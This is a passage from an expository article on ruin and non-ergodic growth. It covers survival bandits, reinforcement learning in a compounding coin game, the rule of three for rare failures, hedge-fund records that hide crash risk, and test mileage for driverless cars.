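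The best time to switch arms depends on how many rounds remain, because time spent on arm 2 is worthwhile only if enough rounds are left to profit from the larger reserve. Riou and colleagues therefore conjecture that a policy can't be Pareto-optimal for reward unless it is given the horizon.

### Giving each arm its own allowance

Riou and colleagues call the plan of separate shares EXPLOIT. The agent may pull any arm whose share, adjusted for that arm's wins and losses, is still positive. The order of the pulls does not affect the probability of ruin. The agent goes broke only if every arm would eventually exhaust its share, and this depends on the rewards the arms produce, not on when the agent collects them. Every rule for choosing among the permitted arms therefore reaches the Pareto bound. If the budget is divided equally among the arms, one such rule is to pull the arm with the highest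 total reward so far.

This freedom lets a designer add a good learning rule without reducing safety. EXPLOIT-UCB uses the upper confidence bound method (UCB), which scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms the agent has pulled less often. It then pulls the arm with the highest score among those that still have money in their share.

Its weakness is that it never returns to an arm whose share is gone, even once the agent is rich. In the three-arm example, each arm gets 3 units. The probability of ruin is 6.4 per cent, but the agent loses all 3 units assigned to arm 1, which has the highest average reward, with probability 0.8^3, or 51 per cent. In 45 per cent of all runs, the agent survives but settles permanently on arm 2. Its long-run reward averages about 0.071 a round over all runs, compared with 0.094 for an agent with the same risk of ruin that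 always found arm 1 in the end.

EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE solves this by giving the arms new allowances when the reserve has grown. It starts in the same way, but when the reserve reaches nB² units, where the designer chooses n, it divides them equally among all the arms and starts exploring again. It does the same at 2nB², 3nB² and so on. With B = 9 and n = 1, it first reopens all the arms at 81 units and gives each 27.

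The renewed exploration adds very little risk. If the probability of ruin is p with a budget of B, it is p^(nB) with a budget of nB², because the shares are nB times as large. In the three-arm example, with n = 1, this is 0.064^9, or about 2 in 100 billion. Later restarts are even safer. Riou and colleagues prove that when n grows slowly with the horizon, for example as its logarithm, a surviving agent earns nearly as much per round in the long run as one that knew the best arm. The policy as a whole is then Pareto-optimal for reward.

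They proved the last result only for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. If losses can be fractions of a unit, an arm's last loss may take it past its share of the budget, just as an insurer's last claim can exceed its remaining capital. The bounds then no longer match exactly, and whether the algorithm remains Pareto-optimal is an open question.

Their simulations used the three arms above, a horizon of 20,000 rounds and 200 runs per policy. They also included Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

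| Policy | Runs that ended in ruin |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% |
| UCB | 10% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 1 | 8% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 10 | 4.5% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 100 | 7.5% |

Thompson sampling clearly carries the highest risk of ruin, but 200 runs are too few to rank the others with confidence. Theory gives a ruin probability of about 6.4 per cent for all four versions of EXPLOIT, with a typical sampling error of 1.7 percentage points. With n = 100 the agent would need 8,100 units before it reopened the arms, and even the best arm earns only about 2,000 in 20,000 rounds. That version therefore behaves exactly like EXPLOIT-UCB, and the gap between their ruin rates of 7.5 and 5.5 per cent must be chance. The version with n = 10 had the lowest regret. EXPLOIT-UCB had about as much regret as Thompson sampling, despite far fewer ruins, because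 it so often gave up on the best arm.

### What a safe action changes

An agent in a survival bandit must pull an arm in every round. In a bandit with knapsacks it may skip rounds, as *Budget-Constrained Multi-Armed Bandits with Multiple Plays* (2020) notes, but skipping refills nothing. Kumar and Kleinberg's model has a null action that earns no reward but, on average, refills every resource. When any resource falls below one unit, the agent must take the null action until it has enough to continue, so running out delays the agent instead of ending the game.

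Suppose the agent with the 60 and 40 per cent arms can pause, and that its reserve grows by 0.1 units per round of waiting. It pulls each arm 100 times and keeps the one that won more often. This picks the good arm more than 99 per cent of the time. Even if the agent lost all 200 pulls, it would need only 190 units beyond its initial 10, or about 1,900 rounds of waiting. That delay is long, but it doesn't grow with the horizon. Without the pause, the agent has at least a 13.2 per cent risk of running out of units and losing all later rounds.

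Kumar and Kleinberg show that an agent that knows the averages can keep its regret below a constant however long the game lasts. If it must learn them, its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The policy for a known game keeps the reserve near a target proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds left. The agent favours actions that refill the reserve when it is below the target and actions that spend it when it is above. The target is high enough to make long waits rare, and it falls towards zero at the end, when unused resources would be wasted. The learning version first tries all the arms in turn, pausing when it must, until it can tell which ones belong in the best mixture.

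These results require the reserve to recover. If pausing leaves the reserve unchanged, an agent with one unit left can avoid ruin by waiting for ever, but it can't earn anything without risking that unit. Kumar and Kleinberg show that if no mixture of actions makes every resource grow on average, their problem becomes much like the original bandits-with-knapsacks problem. Some weighted total of the resources then doesn't grow on average, whatever the agent does.

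Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, use a safe action differently. The agent has a default action and must always keep its total reward to at least a fixed share of what the default would have earned. If the default earns one unit a round and the share is 90 per cent, the agent must take the default nine times before it can risk one action that may earn nothing. Riou and colleagues object that neither kind of safe action exists in most situations that interest them. An investor with no money left can't wait for her capital to refill, and pausing a medical trial can't undo harm to its patients.

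The agent doesn't always have to know in advance which action is safe. Riou and colleagues give the example of K arms, at least one of which never loses. If no single pull can lose more than one unit, an agent that always pulls the arm with the highest average so far is certain to survive with a budget slightly above K − 1 units. It stops pulling an arm as soon as that arm's total is negative, so it loses at most one unit in total on each of the K − 1 arms that may be unsafe. With a trap that causes irreversible harm at once, the agent has no earlier loss to learn from.

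### Simulations of simpler rules

Other researchers have looked for rules that work well in practice without proving them optimal. Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023), in *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, changed how UCB combines an arm's average with the exploration bonus. They tuned the rule on ordinary two-armed problems, where the best setting gave the bonus a weight of only 21 per cent, and then tried it on survival problems with 8, 32 or 128 arms and budgets of 80, 320 and 1,280 units respectively. One arm won 55 per cent of the time and each of the others 45 per cent. Over 10,000 runs of up to 50,000 rounds, their rule had the highest survival rate and the largest average budget in all three cases. Thompson sampling, which is often among the best methods when ruin is impossible, survived much less often with 128 arms.

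In all three cases in this test, the budget is only 10 units per arm. The argument about the two arms also works for more arms, and it shows that any rule without a built-in preference for the right arm has a probability of ruin of at least (9/11)^10, or about 13 per cent. Better algorithms can therefore approach a survival rate of 87 per cent in this test but can't exceed it. By comparison, an agent that knew the good arm would go broke from 80 units about once in 10 million runs.

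Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, put the fear of ruin directly into the agent's objective, which is

expected gain in the budget − λ × probability of ruin.

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. To estimate this quantity for an arm, the agent simulates 100 possible futures by drawing repeatedly from the rewards it has already seen from that arm. It then adds the usual exploration bonus and pulls the arm with the highest score. The method works for rewards of any size.

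They tested it over 500 rounds with eight arms, whose average rewards were between −0.01 and 0.01 a round. The agent started with only 0.5 units, and single rewards typically varied by about 0.1. Each policy was run 1,000 times, and runs that ended in ruin counted as a final budget of zero.

| Policy | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
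| λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

UCB is a weak baseline in this test because its exploration bonus is far larger than the rewards. After 400 rounds, an arm whose average is 0.01 higher than another's gets only about one extra pull in 50, so the agent chooses almost evenly among the arms. Perotto and colleagues proposed a version that explores less when the budget is low, but it did hardly better here, with 20.4 per cent of runs surviving.

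Even with λ = 0, the agent partly accounts for ruin, since a simulated future that ends early earns nothing more. An agent that could calculate its expected final budget exactly and plan its pulls accordingly would maximize its average budget with this setting. In the simulations, however, λ = 100 produced more survivors and a larger average budget than λ = 0. The extra caution probably corrects for the agent's errors, as a smaller stake does for a bettor who estimates the odds from a few flips. It also keeps the exploration bonus from sending the agent back to arms that have already proved dangerous. Raising λ to 1,000 lowered the average budget and raised survival by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

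## Can reinforcement learning maximise growth along a single run?

The agents in bandit problems could run out of budget. In the coin game, where a stake gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent, the danger is instead staking more than the Kelly fraction of 25 per cent. Baumann and colleagues tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn from experience to stake that fraction.

They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, with its usual settings. In each round the agent chose what share of its wealth to stake, and its reward was the change in its wealth. After 100,000 training games, it played 100 test games, each with 1,000 rounds and a starting wealth of 100 coins. They then trained a second agent in the same way, but rewarded it with the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The table compares both agents with calculated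 results for two constant stakes.

| Player | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded with wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| PPO, rewarded with log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Constant stake of 25% | 49,800 | 25 million |
| Constant stake of 100% | practically 0 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

The first agent lost nearly everything in a typical game. Its mean of 115 came from too few games to include its rare big wins. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the mean was about 48,000, so the first agent beat the second on the mean, which it was trained to maximise.

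The first agent's objective explains only part of its failure. A constant stake of 25 per cent would have given it far higher median and mean wealth, so it also did poorly at maximising expected wealth. PPO has to estimate that expectation from sampled games, which rarely include the largest wins. The second agent also fell short of its goal. Its median and mean both match those of a constant stake of about 10 per cent, well below the best constant stake. Results also varied between training runs, and some agents trained on log wealth got stuck at staking nothing.

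### Why a longer average does not help

Average-reward reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward per round as the number of rounds grows without limit. The algorithm takes the expected value before averaging over time, so its result can differ from the time average of a single run. Over 100 rounds of the coin game, the expected gain per round is about 130 coins for a full stake and 2.5 coins for a 25 per cent stake. The gap widens in longer games, so this method also favours staking everything.

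Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, show that the result can depend on whether one takes the expected value before or after letting time run to infinity. In one of their examples, a process repeatedly multiplies its total by 2 or by 1/3, with equal probability. The average factor is 7/6, so the expected total grows without limit. But almost every run tends to zero, as in the coin game, so the expected value is zero if one takes the limit of each run first.

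The best action can also differ between the two goals. Baier and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either multiply its total by 4 and stop, or double it and then keep doubling with probability 2/5 each time. The second action multiplies the total by 6 on average, but in 60 per cent of cases it doubles the total only once. It gives an average of 5/3 doublings, while the first action always gives 2, so the total of an agent that faces this choice repeatedly will grow faster with the first.

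Average-reward learning would work in the coin game if the reward were the change in log wealth, because those changes are ergodic. In larger problems, the calculation can still be hard. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a product of growth factors tends to zero or to infinity is at least as hard as comparing two products of very large powers, and nobody has proved that a computer can always make that comparison quickly.

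### Learning a transformation from data

A designer who knows that gains multiply can specify the logarithm as the transformation. Baumann and colleagues developed a way to learn a suitable transformation from recorded returns when the designer does not know how rewards behave.

They look for a function h whose changes vary equally widely at high and low returns. Let v(u) be the variance of the next change when the return so far is u. The function is then

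h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), with the integral running from 0 to x.

The slope of h is low where changes are typically large and high where they are small. In an additive game the variance is constant, so h is a straight line. In the coin game the standard deviation is proportional to wealth, so the slope is proportional to 1/u and h is the logarithm (measured from some positive starting point, since the logarithm of zero is infinite). For the farmer with the square field, the variance is roughly proportional to the area, and h is the square root of the area. In all three cases the formula agrees with the ergodicity transformation from the theory of growth.

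To estimate h, the program records a game and plots the logarithm of each squared change against the return just before it. It fits a smooth curve through the points, converts the curve back into an estimate of v, and adds up the slopes to get h. The agent then trains on changes in h instead of changes in the return. The method is approximate because changes with constant variance can still have an average that depends on wealth, which makes them non-ergodic.

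For the coin game, Baumann and colleagues learned the transformation h from a single game played at full stake. A PPO agent trained with h reached a median of about 17,500 coins and a mean of about 957,000. It did better than the agent trained on the logarithm, but the logarithm is the exact transformation for this game, so the difference probably comes from chance in training.

In other tasks the best transformation may change with the policy. Baumann and colleagues therefore built the method into REINFORCE, an algorithm that runs a whole episode before adjusting the policy, and relearned h after every episode. They tested it on two small simulated tasks. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In reacher, it moves the tip of a jointed arm to a target. After training, they checked whether the policies still worked with a pole twice as long and one link of the arm 50%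 longer.

Over five runs, the transformation improved performance slightly on cart-pole. The improvement was large on reacher, where the agent with the transformation coped with the longer link while the standard agent ended up close to the lowest possible reward. The method needs a complete record of returns before it can fit the curve, so algorithms that learn after every step can't use it yet.

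### Exponential utility

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also transforms returns, usually with an exponential function. In the version that Baumann and colleagues examine, a return of R has the value

β × e^(βR),

where a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. As Baier and colleagues point out, an exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product. The logarithm does the opposite, so the two transformations suit different problems.

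Baumann and colleagues show that applying the exponential to returns makes their changes ergodic when returns grow like the logarithm of time. A robot arm can behave this way, progressing quickly towards its target at first and more slowly as it gets close. Wealth in the coin game instead grows or shrinks exponentially. An agent that maximises exponential utility would stake the same number of coins regardless of its wealth. With β = −0.01, it would stake about 25 coins, which is the growth-optimal stake for a player with 100 coins but only a hundredth of the optimal stake for a player with 10,000. In the experiments, the risk-averse agents all learned to stake nothing, and the risk-seeking ones produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

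### Adding growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, leave the rewards as they are and add an estimate of growth to the agent's objective:

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × growth rate.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with λ = 1 only growth counts.

If returns multiply, the average growth factor per step over N steps is the N-th root of the ratio of the final return to the initial one. This fails when returns can be negative, because the ratio of two negative returns is positive. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the N-th root of the total's absolute value and restore the sign. They call the result a modified geometric mean, although a geometric mean is the root of a product and this is the root of a sum.

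It still favours cautious stakes in the coin game. Suppose the window covers two rounds and the agent has 100 coins. If it stakes everything, it gains 125 coins with probability ¼, loses 10 with probability ½, and loses 64 with probability ¼. Its average gain is about 10 coins, but the average of the signed square roots is −0.8, because taking roots shrinks the large gain more than the smaller losses. At a stake of 25 per cent, this average is +0.8. It is highest at a stake of about 32 per cent, which is close but not equal to the Kelly fraction. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues report that an agent trained this way with λ = 1 learned a winning policy.

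Sheng and Baumann tested the method on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and on a cart-pole task that pays +1 for each step the pole stays up and −1 if it falls. They compared it with multi-step Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of an action from the next few rewards. Every positive λ they tried gave better results on Lunar Lander with two-step windows, and most did on cart-pole with five-step windows.

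It is unclear why the method helped on cart-pole. Five successful steps have a total reward of 5 and a score of 1.38, while four successful steps and a fall have a total reward of 3 and a score of 1.25. The fall lowers the total by 40 per cent but the score by only 10 per cent, so the score alone gives the agent less reason to avoid falling. In the Lunar Lander comparison, Sheng and Baumann describe their baseline as using overlapping windows, while their own agent used separate ones, so some of the improvement may come from the windows and not from λ.

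Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the agent already knows the true growth rate, which in practice it must estimate. The framework assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible destruction. So far the method works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, and users must find good values of λ and N by trial and error.

### Training over repeated rounds

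Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, train agents that face the same decision several times in each episode and carry their wealth from one round into the next, so that they experience how gains and losses compound. The method leaves the reward and the objective unchanged.

In the first task, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves wealth with probability p and doubles it otherwise. The risky action has the higher expected wealth if p is below 0.53, but the higher growth rate only if p is below 0.37. Between these values, an agent that maximises expected wealth takes the risky action even though the safe one has the higher growth rate. At p = 0.45, for example, the risky action multiplies expected wealth by 1.325, but its long-run growth factor is only 1.07.

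Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each value of p. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. When an episode contained a single decision, the agents switched to the safe action near the first threshold. When it contained several decisions, the switch moved towards the second threshold. The same group had earlier found this shift with simpler agents that stored their estimates in a table.

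In the second task, the agents chose what share of their wealth to invest in a gamble that multiplies the investment by 3 or by 0.2. They used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates how good the result will be. With one round per episode, the agents mostly invested everything or nothing, as an expected-value maximiser would. With up to 20 rounds, their choices came close to the Kelly fraction. Training a single agent to handle every probability of winning was harder and needed longer episodes.

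But the reward in this task is still the final gain in wealth, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would invest everything whenever the gamble was favourable, regardless of the number of rounds. With even chances of winning and losing, investing everything for 20 rounds multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000, while investing the Kelly fraction of 37.5 per cent multiplies it by only 58. However, about 87 per cent of the expected wealth from investing everything comes from games with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in 5,000 games. In a typical game, an agent that invests everything loses more than 99 per cent of its money.

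Repeated rounds therefore seem to work because the agents rarely see the outcomes that would justify the riskier policy. Verbruggen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that typical outcomes dominate an agent's experience. If so, the result depends on the amount of training and how strongly the algorithm responds to a rare success. More training or a better estimate of expected wealth could lead the agent back to investing everything. PPO's failure in the coin game also shows that rewards from many rounds do not always produce good growth.

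Longer episodes are better justified for the delivery robot, because its safe route has the higher expected return in a long enough run. A more accurate estimate of expected return would then make the agent more likely to choose the safe route.

### Ergodic rewards and ergodic decision processes

Reinforcement learning researchers describe an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Such a process is ergodic if, under every fixed policy, the agent ends up moving among the same set of states wherever it started. This textbook definition is slightly weaker than requiring that the agent can reach any state from any other. Rewards are ergodic if their time average equals their ensemble average, which is a different property from both of these conditions on states.

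In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues prove a link between the two ideas for environments with finitely many states. Suppose a policy leads the agent to a single group of states that it keeps revisiting without following a fixed cycle. If the reward depends only on the current move, the time average of the rewards then equals the expected reward in the distant future. For the expected reward to equal the time average from the first step, the agent's probability of starting in each state must also match its long-run probability of being there.

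The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that never leaves its starting state and earns one point at every step has ergodic rewards, even if there are other states it can never reach. Baumann and colleagues had earlier offered a mistaken example of the reverse case, an ergodic process with non-ergodic rewards. Their agent moves at random between a state that pays +1 and one that pays −1, and they argue that the averages differ because the variance of its total reward grows without limit. After 10,000 steps the total is typically about 100 points from zero, but the average per step is only about 0.01 from zero, and it keeps approaching the expected value of zero. The theorem in the later tutorial covers this kind of process.

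The coin game fails the conditions because each reward depends on wealth, and therefore on earlier rewards. A designer can partly fix this by including wealth in the state. The next reward then depends only on the current state, the stake and the toss, as a Markov decision process requires. But wealth never settles into a stable distribution, so the theorem still does not apply. The objective is also unchanged, so an agent that maximises expected wealth will still stake everything.

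An ergodic policy can still be unsafe. If the delivery robot always takes the direct route, it ends up destroyed whatever state it starts in, so there is a single final state and the policy is ergodic. If it always takes the safe route, a working robot keeps working and a destroyed one stays destroyed, so there are two separate final states and the policy is not ergodic.

The tutorial also considers a robot that may start in a small town or a big city, which carry different risks of destruction. A policy that maximises the average over both places may be wrong in each. The robot would do better to find out where it is and act accordingly. An ordinary maximiser of expected return would do the same if it could observe which one it was in.

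### Are the trained agents more robust?

The coin game gives clear evidence that rewarding log wealth makes a typical run more successful. A designer who knows the rules could get the same benefit from an ordinary algorithm by rewarding it for the logarithm of final wealth. Economists and supporters of ergodicity economics disagree about whether maximising log wealth is the right goal.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The largest improvement in the tests by Baumann and colleagues came on reacher, where the arm can't destroy itself and gains don't multiply, so non-ergodic growth is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that steadier returns may also be easier for a learning algorithm to improve, in which case the agent may have just learned the task better. Lengthening a link also tests how well a policy transfers to a slightly different machine, rather than whether it avoids rare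 disasters.

All the benchmarks are small, and nobody yet has a standard measure of how far their rewards are from ergodic. Baumann and colleagues name the lack of such a measure as an open problem in the tutorial. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a method helps because it deals with non-ergodic rewards or for another reason.

A transformation learned from past returns also can't reveal an absorbing state that the agent has never entered. A delivery robot on the direct route has a 61 per cent chance of completing its first 50 trips. If it does, its record contains 50 rewards of 90 points, and the fitted transformation is a straight line, as it would be after 50 trips on the safe route. If the robot is destroyed, all later changes in its return are zero, and the method can't take their logarithm. Training over repeated trips in a simulator can reveal the danger if the simulator includes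 it and lets a destroyed robot start again. A robot that learns only from its own deliveries would discover the danger only when it was destroyed.

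## Why can a strategy win for years and still be ruinous?

A delivery robot that has completed 50 trips has the same record whether its chance of being destroyed on each trip is 1 per cent or zero. Investors face this problem with any strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally loses far more than it has earned.

Suppose a strategy gains 1 unit with probability 99.5 per cent and loses 300 units otherwise. Its expected result per round is

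0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 300 = −0.505,

a loss of about half a unit. Yet 0.995^100 is 0.61, so 61 per cent of players see no loss in 100 rounds, and 29 per cent see none in 250. A player with a clean record has gained exactly 1 unit every time. Her results have an average of +1 and a standard deviation of zero, while the true standard deviation is about 21 units. The roulette player who doubles her stake after each loss can build up a similar record before the run of losses that takes her reserve.

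### The rule of three

If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n, and call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a rate of 3 per cent.

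The strategy above breaks even if it fails once in 301 rounds. After 100 clean rounds, the rule still allows a failure rate of 3 per cent, and at that rate the player would lose about 8 units a round. She would need about 900 clean rounds before she could say with 95 per cent confidence that the strategy was profitable. At the true failure rate, about 1 per cent of players get that far and wrongly conclude that the strategy is profitable.

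The limit of 3/n is a cautious figure, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it in later calculations may backfire, and that Bayesians who try to assume nothing can reach conflicting conclusions. For example, after 200 clean rounds of the strategy, a player who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely estimates the rate at 1/202. She expects to lose 0.49 units a round and should stop. If she had begun with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice that gives more weight to rates near zero and one, she would estimate the rate at 1/402 and expect to gain 0.25 units a round, so she should go on. She can't tell from the record which estimate is right, but she might be able to if she knew how the strategy makes its money.

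### When losses vary in size

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how large they are. With heavy-tailed losses, much of the average loss can come from losses larger than any in the record.

If losses are at least 1 unit and exceed x units with probability x^(−1.2), their mean is 6 units. One loss in 1,000 is larger than 316 units, and these losses contribute 32 per cent of the mean. A record of 1,000 losses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, and in that case its expected average is about 4.1 units. If losses are exponentially distributed, the largest 0.1 per cent contribute less than 1 per cent of the mean, so missing them barely changes the average.

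The variance is an even worse guide. These heavy-tailed losses have infinite variance, but the variance calculated from any actual history of losses is finite, so it gives no sign that anything is wrong. The largest loss so far is also a poor guide to the next record loss, which is six times as large on average.

It is hard to estimate how often a rare event happens, even after it has occurred a few times. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considers an event with a 5 per cent chance each year. To estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point, an investor would need 475 years of data. She would need less if she assumed normally distributed returns, but hedge-fund returns have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

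### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good such a record can look. The fund sells put options on the S&P 500 index. A put option insures its buyer against a fall by giving them the right to sell an asset at an agreed price, the strike price. The seller keeps the buyer's payment but must cover the difference if the market price ends below the strike. The fund's options have strike prices about 7 per cent below the current index and at most three months to run, so it pays out only after a fairly large fall.

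Lo simulated the fund with actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The table includes its Sharpe ratio, a common performance measure equal to the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
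| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

(Lo lists the last row as total returns of 2,721 and 367 per cent, but compounding his monthly figures shows that they are final values.) The fund made money in every calendar year. In August and September 1998, when Russia's default shook the markets, it lost 32 per cent, but it recovered the whole loss in the next two months and finished the year up 87 per cent. An investor might easily have concluded that the fund had passed a severe test.

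Lo's list of trades shows how close the fund was to ruin. In December 1991 it had $10 million and sold options with a strike price of 360 on 230,000 units of the index, which stood at 387. A fall of about 19 per cent by the expiry date would have cost the fund everything. The index had fallen by more than that in a single day in October 1987.

Selling this kind of insurance can be sound. Lo notes that reinsurers, who cover catastrophes for a living, know the possible losses and set their reserves accordingly. Buyers may also pay more for the options than the seller loses on them on average, in which case a seller with enough capital earns a real profit. We can't tell from the record of Lo's fund how much of its return was profit of this kind and how much was luck in avoiding a crash.

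Looking at the fund's trades may not help either. In a second simulation, Lo's fund imitates selling options by trading shares in 500 companies, without ever selling an option. As one company's share price falls from $40 to $36.50, the fund raises its holding from 7,057 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw every trade might think the manager was simply buying shares when they were cheap.

Chance also produces good records without any such scheme. If 30 managers have no skill and their yearly Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 30 ratios is 2.04 on average. Databases that drop failed funds make this selection harder to notice.

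### How to imitate a skilled manager

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) generalize Lo's example. They prove that a manager without skill can copy the returns of any manager who never falls behind a benchmark, such as government bonds, and they calculate how likely the imitator is to succeed.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the safe return by 10 per cent every year. An imitator with $100 million sells 110 million options that each pay $1 if the share index is below a certain level on a certain day. He picks the level so that each option sells for about 9.1 cents. The sale brings in $10 million, so he now has $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer. If the options expire worthless, he has matched the skilled manager's 10 per cent. Otherwise, he loses the whole fund.

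If the options are fairly priced, the chance of losing in any one year is about 9.1 per cent, and it can be lower because buyers usually pay extra for insurance. He therefore survives ten years with probability at least 1/1.1^10, or 38.6 per cent. The gambler's ruin formula for a fair game gives the same figure. Ten years of success multiply his fund by 2.59 relative to the safe return, and a gambler in a fair game has a 1 in 2.59 chance of multiplying his money by that much. Smaller gains are easier to fake, and an imitator who claims to beat the safe return by 2 per cent a year lasts ten years with probability 82 per cent.

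The imitator does not need to know how the skilled manager earns her returns, and he may not know that he is an imitator. Foster and Young point out that a manager who has only been lucky but believes he has outsmarted the market does the same harm to his investors as a fraud.

### Why fee contracts fail to screen him out

Many hedge funds charge a yearly fee of 2 per cent of the fund plus 20 per cent of returns above a benchmark. If bonds earn 5 per cent and a $100 million fund attracts no new money, the imitator's expected fees over ten years are about $42 million, even though the imitator adds nothing to the expected return. The skilled manager's expected fees are about $74 million. (Foster and Young get more than $80 million for the skilled manager because they apply a fee rate based on the fund's opening value to its closing value.)

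One of the four remedies Foster and Young examine is a high-water mark, under which a manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This doesn't affect the imitator, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it fails.

Investors can also delay the 20 per cent bonus until the end of the ten years. The imitator then receives about $43 million if the fund survives, but the fund has a 61 per cent chance of failing, so the expected bonus is about $17 million. Foster and Young call the $43 million an expected value, but it leaves out the chance of failure. Even $17 million is attractive to someone who has no skill and whose trades cost almost nothing.

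A third remedy requires the manager to keep some of his own money in the fund. But the fund's bet is fair, so on average he loses nothing, and he may be able to cancel the risk with trades outside the fund.

The last remedy is a penalty. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million, which earns the safe return but is forfeited if the fund fails. The imitator has a 61 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so he takes part only if his fees after ten good years are at least $15.9 million. The skilled manager will not lose her deposit, but she could have invested it herself and earned $15.9 million more than the safe return, so she demands the same fees. A penalty large enough to deter the imitator therefore also deters the skilled manager.

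These calculations assume an imitator who cares only about his expected earnings. The chance of failure might deter a cautious one, although Foster and Young reply that he could spread the risk by opening several funds with independent bets. In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version published in 2010, they conclude that no pay scheme can separate the skilled from the unskilled on past returns alone. Investors also need to see a manager's positions and strategy and, as Lo's second fund shows, be able to interpret them.

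### Manipulation-proof measures

The Sharpe ratio is easy to manipulate because it treats every fluctuation as equally bad. A manager can raise it by giving up the chance of very large gains, or by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, worked out when a measure exists that a manager without information can't expect to improve by such trades. It is based on the average of a power utility function over the past returns:

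score = 1/(1 − γ) × ln{average of [(1 + r)/(1 + s)]^(1 − γ)}.

Here r is the fund's return in each period, s is the safe return, and γ is the measure of risk aversion from the debate about expected utility. When γ is 1, the score is the growth rate above the safe return, which Kelly's rule maximises.

A bet that gains 5 per cent in ten years out of eleven and loses 50 per cent in the other is fair, but with γ = 1 and a safe return of zero, its long-run score is −1.9 per cent a year. Holding cash scores zero, so the measure correctly ranks the bet below cash once the bad years appear in the record. But 39 per cent of managers who make this bet every year have no bad year in ten. They score +4.9 per cent, the same as a manager who reliably earns 5 per cent.

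Lo's fund would also have passed. With γ = 3, its monthly returns give a score of about 3.1 per cent a month before subtracting interest, compared with 1.2 per cent for the index. The measure removes a manager's incentive to manipulate his expected score, but it can't reflect a crash that has not happened. Fee contracts are harder to fix than the measure because a score can fall without limit after a disaster, but investors can't take more from a manager than he has.

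### How many test miles does a driverless car need?

Engineers who test learned systems also have to judge rare failures from mostly clean records. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a fleet must drive

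3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. In 2016, no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles.

That distance is now within reach. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

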